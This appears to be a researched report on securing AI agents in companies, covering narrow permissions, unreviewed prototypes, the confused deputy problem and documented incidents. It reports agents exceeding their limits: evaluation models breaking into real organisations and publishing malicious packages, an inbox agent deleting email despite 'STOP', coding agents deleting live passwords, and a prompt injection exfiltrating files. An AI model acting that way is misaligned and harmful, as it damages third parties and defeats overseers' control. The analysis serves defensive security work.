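All 12 completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. Agents often ran out of time trying blocked approaches, or finished with a wrong solution.

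Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the tasks required something the policy prohibited. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions before they hit an error, but a company could tell its agents in advance. The policy was the same for every task, so the results show the loss from a general lockdown. Access fitted well to each task should cause a smaller loss.

### Objections to narrow access

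Critics of task-based access point out that people describe tasks loosely. Given the task "Resolve all failed invoices", a classifier might let the agent cancel them. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much access even when the task is clear, and that the agent can restate the task for the user to confirm. They are right about OAuth, but people who approve prompts without reading them may also confirm a restated task without reading it.

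Clearer wording probably helps more. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the models that approve or block actions in three coding agents. With ordinary requests, Claude Code's checker allowed 13 of 24 actions it should have blocked and blocked 19 of 52 it should have allowed. The researchers then wrote eight short statements of what each kind of task covers. These were enough to determine the right answer in all 389 cases they observed. The analyst could do the same with one sentence: "Correct the three listed fields, and never cancel an invoice."

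A more practical worry is that refusals drive engineers back to granting broad permissions. If a company gives agents 500 tasks a week and the classifier refuses something necessary in 21% of them, staff have 105 blocked tasks to sort out. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 17 hours a week, and someone is likely to suggest giving the agents the administrator role instead. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) warns that refusing agents altogether has a similar effect, because employees then adopt them without telling the security team.

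Before a permission service starts blocking anything, it can record what it would have refused for a few weeks, so that the company can correct the most common mistakes first. Cloudflare recommends using these records to propose wider or narrower permissions, which apply only to future tasks and only after someone has reviewed them. That way, a stuck agent can't get more access just by repeating its request.

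Narrow policies also take work to write and maintain. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Software can do some of this work. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that removes a permission and checks whether a coding agent can still complete its task. If it can, the permission was probably unnecessary. This method finds excess permissions that a normal successful run would not reveal, but a test in March would also flag a permission that the agent needs only at year-end.

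The hardest objection to limiting permissions is that agents can still do harm with the ones they need. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked four agents to clean up a folder with five files. Three deleted the only copy of the live system's passwords. An agent must be able to delete files to clean up a folder, so narrowing its tools wouldn't have protected the passwords, but a backup would have.

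An agent restricted to approved destinations can still leak data. InfoQ (2026) reports that a malicious file caused Anthropic's Cowork agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The agent could contact only approved addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own file service, where the attacker had an account. Anthropic now checks whose account the agent is using as well as the address. Surapani and colleagues add that permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent could combine a colleague's calendar, location and emails to infer something that none of them reveals alone.

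### Measuring more than prevented harm

An agent with no permissions does no damage, so a test that counts only prevented harm would favour the most restrictive system. *SudoBench* (2026) avoids this by pairing each request that an agent should refuse with one that it should carry out. In tests with instructions hidden in outside content, models with full information about what was authorised correctly handled 92% of the requests they should have refused, but only 54% of those they should have carried out.

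Surapani and colleagues also want evaluations to measure delay, the burden on users and compatibility with a company's existing access systems, and to check whether a usable record of the agent's actions survives. Davidovich and colleagues' results suggest that evaluations should also measure the cost per completed task. The labels experiment shows why researchers should check whether agents avoid powerful tools or only use them later.

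Most of these tests also end after one task, but engineers usually widen access over weeks, as refusals add up. A company that tries narrow permissions should therefore count, after three months, how many exceptions staff have added and how many the agent still uses.

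## How prototypes reach real use without a security review

Narrow permissions help only if somebody checks that an agent has them before it starts real work. This is one purpose of a security review, which the manager in the invoice example postponed. Often, though, an agent misses its review without anyone deciding to skip it. The agent begins as a trial, which the rules exempt from review, and people come to rely on it without a formal launch.

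### From demonstration to dependence

Suppose a company requires a security review before any new system goes into production, but not before a trial. A human resources analyst builds an agent to answer questions about holiday and sick pay. The table covers 20 weeks of this invented example.

| Week | What changes | What a reviewer would need to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent answers questions about ten made-up employees on a test system | Whether the test system is cut off from live ones |
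| 3 | The analyst loads 4,000 real staff records for a demonstration to her director | Who can read the records, and where copies end up |
| 5 | The director sends the link to 60 managers | Whether managers can see only their own staff |
| 9 | The agent gets a credential to correct holiday balances | Which fields it can change, and whether anyone can undo a change |
| 14 | The department closes the inbox that used to handle these questions | What happens when the agent fails or gives a wrong answer |
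| 20 | The analyst moves to another job | Who is responsible for the agent and can withdraw its credential |

Every change from week 3 onwards should have triggered a review. But the company's rule covers only going into production, and there was no single week when the agent clearly seemed to do that. In week 5 the analyst could truthfully have called it a trial, and by week 14 nobody would have thought to ask whether it still was.

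The employee who loaded real staff records into the prototype had a good reason, since her director wouldn't learn much from asking about ten imaginary people. She may have meant to delete the records after the meeting. Once the director shared the link, a manager could ask the agent about the sick leave of someone in another team. The agent could then become a confused deputy, using its own access to reveal records the manager wasn't allowed to see.

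A review also becomes harder to act on the longer the company waits. If a reviewer had found a problem in week 3, they could have told the analyst to delete the records, and the company would have lost only one demonstration. In week 14, switching off the agent would leave 4,000 employees with nowhere to send their questions, so the director would probably want to keep it running while the problem was fixed.

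### Four ways to miss a review

The HR analyst never requested a review because the rule didn't seem to apply to her. A rule that named the events in the table might have helped, but a reminder of the existing one wouldn't have. The billing manager in the invoice example knew that the rule applied but put the review off to meet a deadline. A shorter review queue would have helped her. So would a waiver that expired after a week, because someone would then have had to decide whether to renew it.

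An agent can also change after it is approved, so that the approval no longer covers what it does. If a reviewer had approved the HR agent in week 1, colleagues would probably have assumed that the approval also covered the real records and the credential. To prevent this, reviewers can list the data, credentials and users that an approval covers, and make it lapse when any of them changes.

In other cases, an employee connects an agent to a work account without telling anyone, and the security team can't review it because they don't know it exists. The team has to look for such agents, for example by checking the list of active tokens.

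After an incident, outsiders will find it hard to tell these four failures apart. The flaw that caused the harm doesn't prove that there was no review, since a reviewer may have examined the agent and missed the flaw.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets, and all seven crew members died. The temperature at launch was 36°F. The engineers who had worked on the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

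Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she began her research expecting to write about misconduct, after a presidential commission reported that NASA managers had broken internal rules. She examined three of the most controversial apparent violations, found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

Shuttles had been returning with damaged O-rings for years. Engineers examined the damage and made a fix each time. The next flight often came back with less damage or none, which convinced them that they understood the problem. They dismissed unusual damage as unlikely to happen again. Eventually damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that each decision that it was safe to fly became part of the evidence for the next one.

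NASA had also declared the shuttle "operational" after its fourth test flight, although unexpected faults still appeared on every mission. By January 1986 the shuttle had launched 24 times without a disaster, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

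Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025, in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies let language models take consequential actions even though the models don't follow instructions consistently. He says that because this usually goes well, teams relax or drop human oversight, and "temporary" shortcuts become normal practice. Willison (2025) endorsed the essay. He had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing loss. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect an agent.

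Part of the comparison with NASA fits well. Twenty weeks without an incident would reassure the HR department about its agent, even though the agent could still have a weakness that nobody has tried to exploit. Misleading labels also led to less checking in both cases. NASA called an experimental vehicle operational and took its safety too much for granted, while the HR department calls a working system a trial and so avoids a review.

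The largest difference is that NASA did hold its reviews. Before each launch, the shuttle went through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, whose participants were supposed to challenge the engineers' risk assessments. They repeatedly approved flying with damaged O-rings because they depended on the project's own engineers for information. A company could make the same mistake if it introduces a review but lets the reviewer see only the team's description of its agent.

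NASA's engineers could also see the damaged seals after a flight. But a database that anyone can read works normally for its users, so its owner may never see a warning sign. People can get used to a breach only if they know about it. The idea describes the billing manager well, because she knew that her review was overdue, but not the HR analyst, who didn't notice that her trial had ended.

Unlike Vaughan's NASA managers, who were following the rules, the billing manager broke one. She is more like the pilots in an example Schneier relays in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, who repeatedly ignored procedures and checklists before a fatal crash. Writers call both situations normalization of deviance. A company can address behaviour like the pilots' by enforcing its rules, but enforcement wouldn't have prevented the Challenger disaster.

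The evidence for AI agents is also much thinner. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, which let her trace decisions over nearly a decade. Rehberger gives examples of risky products and accidents, but doesn't trace how one company's decisions changed over time. The nearest measurements are of code reviewers, who approved more of agents' work as they gained experience, but the agents may also have improved in that time.

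### Targets for using AI

Some companies reward staff for using AI, which gives teams another reason to start using a prototype early. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon had set targets for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools each week and tracked their consumption on internal leaderboards. Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, also citing the Financial Times, gives the goal as 80% using AI for coding at least once a week.

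PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* reports that Amazon said it has no central mandate for teams to use AI tools and tracks usage to understand cost and efficiency. Both accounts could be true, because a company can set a goal for its developers as a whole without ordering any team to meet it. But the 80% figure comes from the newspaper's reporting, and Amazon didn't confirm it in its reply.

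The leaderboards counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that some employees ran agents on trivial tasks to raise their counts. Amazon had told staff that usage wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway. Some of them used an in-house platform that can start code deployments and sort email. Each pointless task on such a platform is another run in which something could go wrong, with no benefit to the company.

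Other technology companies have had similar problems. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per person. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an engineer at "the Windows maker" admits to inflating their usage to avoid being seen using too little.

Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson called the reported behaviour at Amazon unhealthy, but argued that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. That's a fair defence of having some target. But under a target for weekly use, the HR agent's 60 managers would count from week 5, and the analyst would get no credit for waiting three weeks for a review. A company could avoid this by counting only agents that have passed a review.

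These reports are good evidence that targets lead some staff to use agents needlessly. It is plausible that this also leads to unreviewed agents, but none of the reports links a target to a particular missed review.

### Surveys of unapproved agents

Surveys suggest that many organisations have agents their security teams didn't know about or hadn't approved. But companies that sell ways to control AI have an interest in most of these surveys, and there seems to be no fully independent survey of unapproved agents.

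The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found in a survey that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, and 418 IT and security staff answered it online in January 2026, according to The Paypers. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an organisation could be in the 82% after discovering only one or two agents, and another department might have reviewed them properly.

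In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents. At least half must therefore have been confident despite having found agents they didn't know about. Some may have been confident because they had just found those agents. Only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, so many trials probably have no clear end.

Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the vendor Zenity also publicised, comes closer to measuring lack of approval. In it, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

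Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 21.1%, because it measures the share of organisations that couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. That share might not include an organisation that knew it had 50 unapproved agents. AvePoint, which sells data management software, commissioned the survey of 750 respondents across the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. For AI tools in general, the share of organisations that couldn't tell whether staff were using unsanctioned ones rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026.

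In May 2026, the career platform Resume Now surveyed 1,020 workers, and 76% said they had found their own AI tools and used them for work, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Many of those tools may have been chatbots, and some employers may not have objected. In the same survey, 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, so some of the workers who found their own tools had no approved one to use.

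### Moltbook: a database without access rules

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other, went viral in early 2026. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it because AI had built it from his design.

On 31 January, researchers from the security company Wiz examined the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser and found a key to its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Supabase, which hosted the database, designed this key to be public. Supabase relies on separate rules, called row-level security, to determine which records a visitor can read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so the public key gave everyone an administrator's access.

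Anyone could read 35,000 email addresses on Moltbook, along with private messages and 1.5 million keys that each let its holder take over an agent's account. The agents belonged to about 17,000 people, so the exposure affected far fewer people than there were keys. However, some private messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which an intruder could have used outside Moltbook. Visitors could also edit any post to plant instructions for the agents that read it.

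Moltbook's team fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz reported the problem. They needed four rounds of fixes because, after the first, outsiders could no longer read the most sensitive tables but could still rewrite posts.

Moltbook could have found the fault before opening the site by sending its database a simple request without logging in. The database should have returned an error or an empty list, but when Wiz tried this, it returned agents' keys. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently, so it can't have been hard to discover.

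Wiz doesn't report whether anyone reviewed Moltbook's security before it opened, and a reviewer could have missed the setting. The case shows only that nobody had run this basic test and acted on the result.

### Lilli: 22 addresses that needed no login

Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, had been in production for more than two years when outsiders gained access to its database in February 2026.

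CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, set its own AI agent to attack McKinsey without giving it any login details. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), 22 of which required no login.

One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches to the database. It handled the search terms safely but copied the field names in each request straight into a database command. An outsider could put their own commands in the field names, an old attack called SQL injection. Within two hours, CodeWall's agent could read and change the entire production database.

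CodeWall found that it could access 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an intruder could have altered the advice Lilli gave to consultants without changing its code.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. With help from an outside forensics firm, it found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with CodeWall's totals, which describe what an intruder could have reached. But the two companies seem to disagree about the files. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said these were in separate storage and never at risk. As D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, CodeWall never published the exact requests it used, so outsiders can't settle the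 matter.

CodeWall says that McKinsey's own security scanners had found no issues, and that OWASP's ZAP, a widely used scanner, also missed the injection flaw. But someone could have found the way in by listing every endpoint and trying each without logging in. A few of the 22 open endpoints may have been intentional, but one that wrote to the production database should have stood out.

Neither company says in its account when the open endpoints appeared or what reviews Lilli had passed. Developers may have added the endpoints after an early review, which would mean the approval no longer covered the system, but this is a guess. CodeWall reports that McKinsey took a development environment offline during the repair, which suggests that outsiders could reach that environment too.

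Moltbook and Lilli both had ordinary software faults, and security researchers Rehme, Piontek and Marx argue that such faults are common. They say that companies under pressure to release AI assistants set them up in days or weeks, and that the most severe weaknesses often don't involve manipulating the model. If the researchers are right, a company's usual security staff could catch many of these faults without special knowledge of AI.

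### When an experiment can go without a review

Reviewing every experiment would waste most of the reviewers' time. Suppose a company starts 100 agent experiments a year, 10 of them reach real use, and a basic review takes two days. Reviewing all 100 at the start would take 200 days, close to a full year's work for one specialist, and 180 of those days would go on agents that nobody ends up using. Reviewing only the 10 that reach real use, at five days each, would take 50 days and cover the versions people use.

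Light rules also make staff more willing to tell the security team what they're trying. A trial shows which data and tools an agent needs, so the reviewer can approve a narrower role than they could from a proposal alone.

These advantages are worth having only if a mistake in the experiment can't hurt anyone outside it. An experiment should therefore meet four conditions to be exempt:

- It uses invented data. Deleting the names from real records isn't enough, because a job title and a start date may still identify someone.
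- The agent can't reach any live credentials, including stray ones like the token that the PocketOS agent found.
- Only a few named people can use it. The system should enforce this with a list of accounts, because anyone can forward a link.
- It has an end date, when the test system shuts down automatically.

Someone also has to confirm that the test system is cut off from all other systems, which AI laboratories have sometimes failed to do. If it isn't cut off, an agent with invented data and no credentials could still attack outside systems or send messages to them.

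The HR agent met the first three conditions in week 1 and broke the first in week 3. The analyst could object that a director won't pay for something she has seen only with fictional employees. The company could offer a one-hour review of just that step, which would let the analyst load the records of five volunteers for one day. The director would then see a realistic demonstration that didn't use the other 3,995 employees' records.

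An end date, which the HR agent never had, gives the company a fixed day to decide whether the trial is over. But teams can get around it by extending the trial every month, so the company should allow an extension only if the experiment still meets the other conditions. An agent that people already need for their work should have to pass a full review.

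## How staff instructions lead agents into unsafe actions

An agent that has passed its security review and has only the access it needs can still do damage because of an employee's instructions. Even a reviewer who checked the HR agent's data and credentials couldn't have known what 60 managers would ask it to do.

### Five kinds of unsafe instruction

Instructions from inside a company can cause harm in at least five ways, which often overlap. The table gives an invented prompt for each, with a safer version.

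| Problem | Example prompt | Safer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An open-ended goal with no limits | "Cut our cloud bill by 20% this month." | "List the ten most expensive servers that nobody has used for 90 days. Don't change or delete anything." |
| Pressure to finish despite a refusal | "I don't care what the check says, get the update live tonight." | "If a check blocks the update, stop and tell me which one and why." |
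| A switch to auto-run mode | "Stop asking me and do the rest." | "Edit files in the test folder without asking. Ask before you delete, send or publish anything." |
| A false statement about the environment | "This is only a copy, so you can't break anything." | "Work only on the database called billing-test. If you reach any other, stop and tell me." |
| A request for data the user may not see | "What does everyone in my team earn?" | "What is the published pay range for my grade?" |

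An agent could meet the target for the cloud bill by deleting backups, which cost money every month and which nobody uses until something breaks. The employee could forbid that, but only if she thought of it. Asking the agent to list possible savings is safer because she doesn't have to predict every bad idea, and a person chooses what to switch off. In Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab says that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the means shouldn't be surprised when it meets the goal in ways they never intended.

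An employee with a deadline may see a refusal as an obstacle, whether it comes from a system, such as a failed test that blocks a release, or from the agent itself when it raises a concern. Agents already tend to look for a way around anything that blocks them, as the experiment with tool labels showed, and telling an agent that only finishing counts gives it more reason to do so. It is safer to tell the agent that reporting the problem is an acceptable result.

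Switching an agent to auto-run mode affects the current task and every later one, and people make the switch easily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers in January 2026 that he had decided not to give the company's coding agent, Codex, full access to his computer. He dropped the rule after two hours because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. Altman described no harm from this, but he worried that because agents are so convenient and rarely fail, people will stop taking precautions against failures that could be catastrophic.

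Two hours without a problem are weak evidence that an agent is safe, just as 24 launches without a disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was. The head of the company that makes the agent broke his own rule within an afternoon, so an employer shouldn't rely on staff to keep a similar rule unaided.

Better wording can reduce the risk from most of these instructions, but it can't protect the salary data. The company wants to limit the access of the person who writes that prompt, so the system that holds the data has to enforce the limit.

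### The confused deputy

Suppose all staff at a company share one assistant. The payroll team uses it to answer questions about payslips, so it can read the payroll database. Tom works in marketing and has no access to payroll. Before his appraisal, he asks the assistant what the other 11 people in his team earn.

1. The assistant queries the payroll database with its own credential.
2. The database checks whether the assistant may read salaries, and it may.
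3. The database returns 11 salaries, and the assistant lists them for Tom.

Nothing in this process checks whether Tom may see the salaries. An auditor who looked only at the assistant's permissions would find no fault, because the payroll team needs those permissions. The database's log would show that the assistant had read 11 salaries, but not on whose behalf.

Norm Hardy, a software architect, named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer told the compiler to write its notes to the billing file. The operating system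 checked only that the compiler was allowed to write there, so the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became dangerous later, when someone gave the compiler permission to write in that folder. In the same way, Tom's question would have been harmless before someone connected the assistant to payroll.

Tymshare's fix let the compiler select either its own authority or the customer's for each request. Trying to write to the billing file with the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred a design in which the customer supplies a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so the compiler never has to determine whose permission applies. His company had built an operating system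 on that principle.

A company with a shared assistant can prevent a case like Tom's by having the database identify both the assistant and its user, and release data only if both have access.

| Request for salaries | Check the agent only | Check the person only | Check both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom, through the shared assistant | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| A payroll clerk, through the shared assistant | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
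| A payroll clerk, through an agent meant only for taking meeting notes | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

The last row shows why the database shouldn't check only the person. If it did, every agent that a payroll clerk used could read salaries, whatever the agent's job.

For this to work, the company's login system has to attach Tom's identity to the request in a form the assistant can't change. If the database relied on the assistant to report who was asking, Tom could tell the assistant he was covering for the payroll manager.

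Checking both identities still leaves some gaps. If the assistant keeps a shared memory of past conversations, it could tell Tom a salary that a clerk looked up that morning, without querying the database. An agent that runs overnight has no user present, so the company has to decide whose permissions should limit it. And a payroll clerk who looks up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity passes both checks.

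### Three Anthropic tests that reached real companies

The best-documented case of a false statement about the environment comes from Anthropic, an AI laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges. In these challenges, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments for some of the tests.

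Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explains that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. But internet access had been left open by a misconfiguration, which resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had verified the isolation before the tests began. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

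Anthropic found the problem only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and after failing to get the flag from the practice system, the model found the company's website and broke in. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model wrote at some point in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

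Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use, expecting its fictional target to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

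The third model, an internal research model, lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's systems. Late in the run, it identified the company as real and unconnected to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop on its own. But when researchers later reran the research model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

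A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first review had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, then looked elsewhere and broke into an outside organisation's system. Nobody had told the agent to finish the task whatever happened, but having no way to stop put much the same pressure on it.

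### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as people intend, including within the limits they set. On this view, the models attacked real companies because they had been given misleading information about the environment they were in.

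By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its own operations and the models' alignment. It said it had relied almost entirely on the test environment's configuration for protection, and that the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, it added that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what the models wrote.

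To test how Mythos 5 treated signs that the internet was real, researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. In another test, researchers added evidence of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The false statement in the prompt may have given the model its first reason to think it was in a simulation, but it can't fully explain why the model kept going.

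### What different wording changed

Anthropic also tested whether better instructions would have helped, by adding text to the transcripts and rerunning the models from that point.

| Model | What researchers added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Accessed the real company's site in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only to read |
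| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Quit in every rerun, within four turns of finding its target gone |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and giving it more facts about the company made no difference, but telling it not to access the company did. This supports Anthropic's current advice to outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the description is false, a model may conclude that whatever it reaches must be fake. The instruction still applies even if someone has left the connection open.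 Anthropic also tells testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to check before each test that the isolation works.

The same advice works in an ordinary company. An analyst who tells an agent "you're on the test database" may be wrong, perhaps because a colleague changed a setting that morning. If she writes "change nothing outside billing-test", the agent is less likely to edit live records because of her mistake.

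Still, the reruns probably overstate how well a sentence in the opening prompt would work. Researchers added most of the text shortly before the action they wanted to prevent, whereas the original runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Mythos 5 was already much less likely to follow a reminder after three turns of its own activity. A rule in the opening prompt might have a stronger effect than a reminder halfway through, but that effect would also have to last much longer.

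Stating the limits in the prompt was also not enough in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, where the task could only be solved by exceeding them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore also advises testers to confirm that a task can be solved within its limits. A manager sets the same kind of impossible task by asking an agent to reconcile two accounts without giving it access to one of them.

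### The UK AI Security Institute: internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July 2026. In this case, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, staff deliberately gave agents internet access to let them download tools for a hacking challenge. The institute hadn't told the agents not to use that access against real people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

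In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

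The rate was about one run in 12, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The comparison isn't fair, because Anthropic searched many kinds of test while AISI ran one difficult challenge. But the figures suggest that a low average across all an agent's work can hide a much higher risk on a particular task.

In some runs, a misconfigured prompt contributed to the misbehaviour by leading the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended, so the prompt can't be the only cause.

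AISI's researchers later recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

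AISI, like Anthropic, now attributes its incident partly to alignment and partly to its own set-up. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

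### Summer Yue's inbox: a clear instruction that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her posts, which Willison reproduces, she added a clear instruction, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway.

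Over three minutes, she sent the agent messages that went from asking what it was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue's explanation is that her inbox was too large. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. She says the summary left out her instruction to wait. The same request had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, which presumably never filled the model's memory. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

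Nobody else seems to have confirmed that compaction was the cause. It would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going when she later told it to stop. The software may not have passed her messages to the model until it had finished what it was doing, but that is a guess.

The wording of Yue's instruction doesn't explain why the agent deleted her email. She had said what she wanted, prohibited everything else and required confirmation. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake". If she made a mistake, it was relying on an instruction in the conversation to restrain an agent that had permission to delete her email.

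OpenClaw's developers could have the software repeat such rules after every compaction, or before every action. The results for Mythos 5 suggest this would help, since the reminder worked best when it came last in the model's input. But Mythos 5 still carried on in 10% of those reruns. Yue's agent only needed to read her email and make suggestions. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

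## Missed warnings, disputed blame and what incident counts show

Summer Yue's agent deleted only her own email, and because she posted about it, other people using the same software could take precautions. Safety specialists call an event a near miss if it could easily have done serious harm but did little or none. An organisation can learn about a weakness from a near miss before the weakness does much harm. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents.

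### From a warning to a change

A near miss prevents a later accident only if four things happen. Suppose the invoice agent cancels one paid invoice a month before the bank's faulty file arrives.

1. Someone notices. The clerk sees the cancellation and realises that it's wrong.
2. She passes it on to someone outside her team.
3. Someone with authority understands it. The man who runs the billing system sees that the agent could cancel every invoice in the same way.
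4. The work stops or changes. He takes away the agent's permission to cancel.

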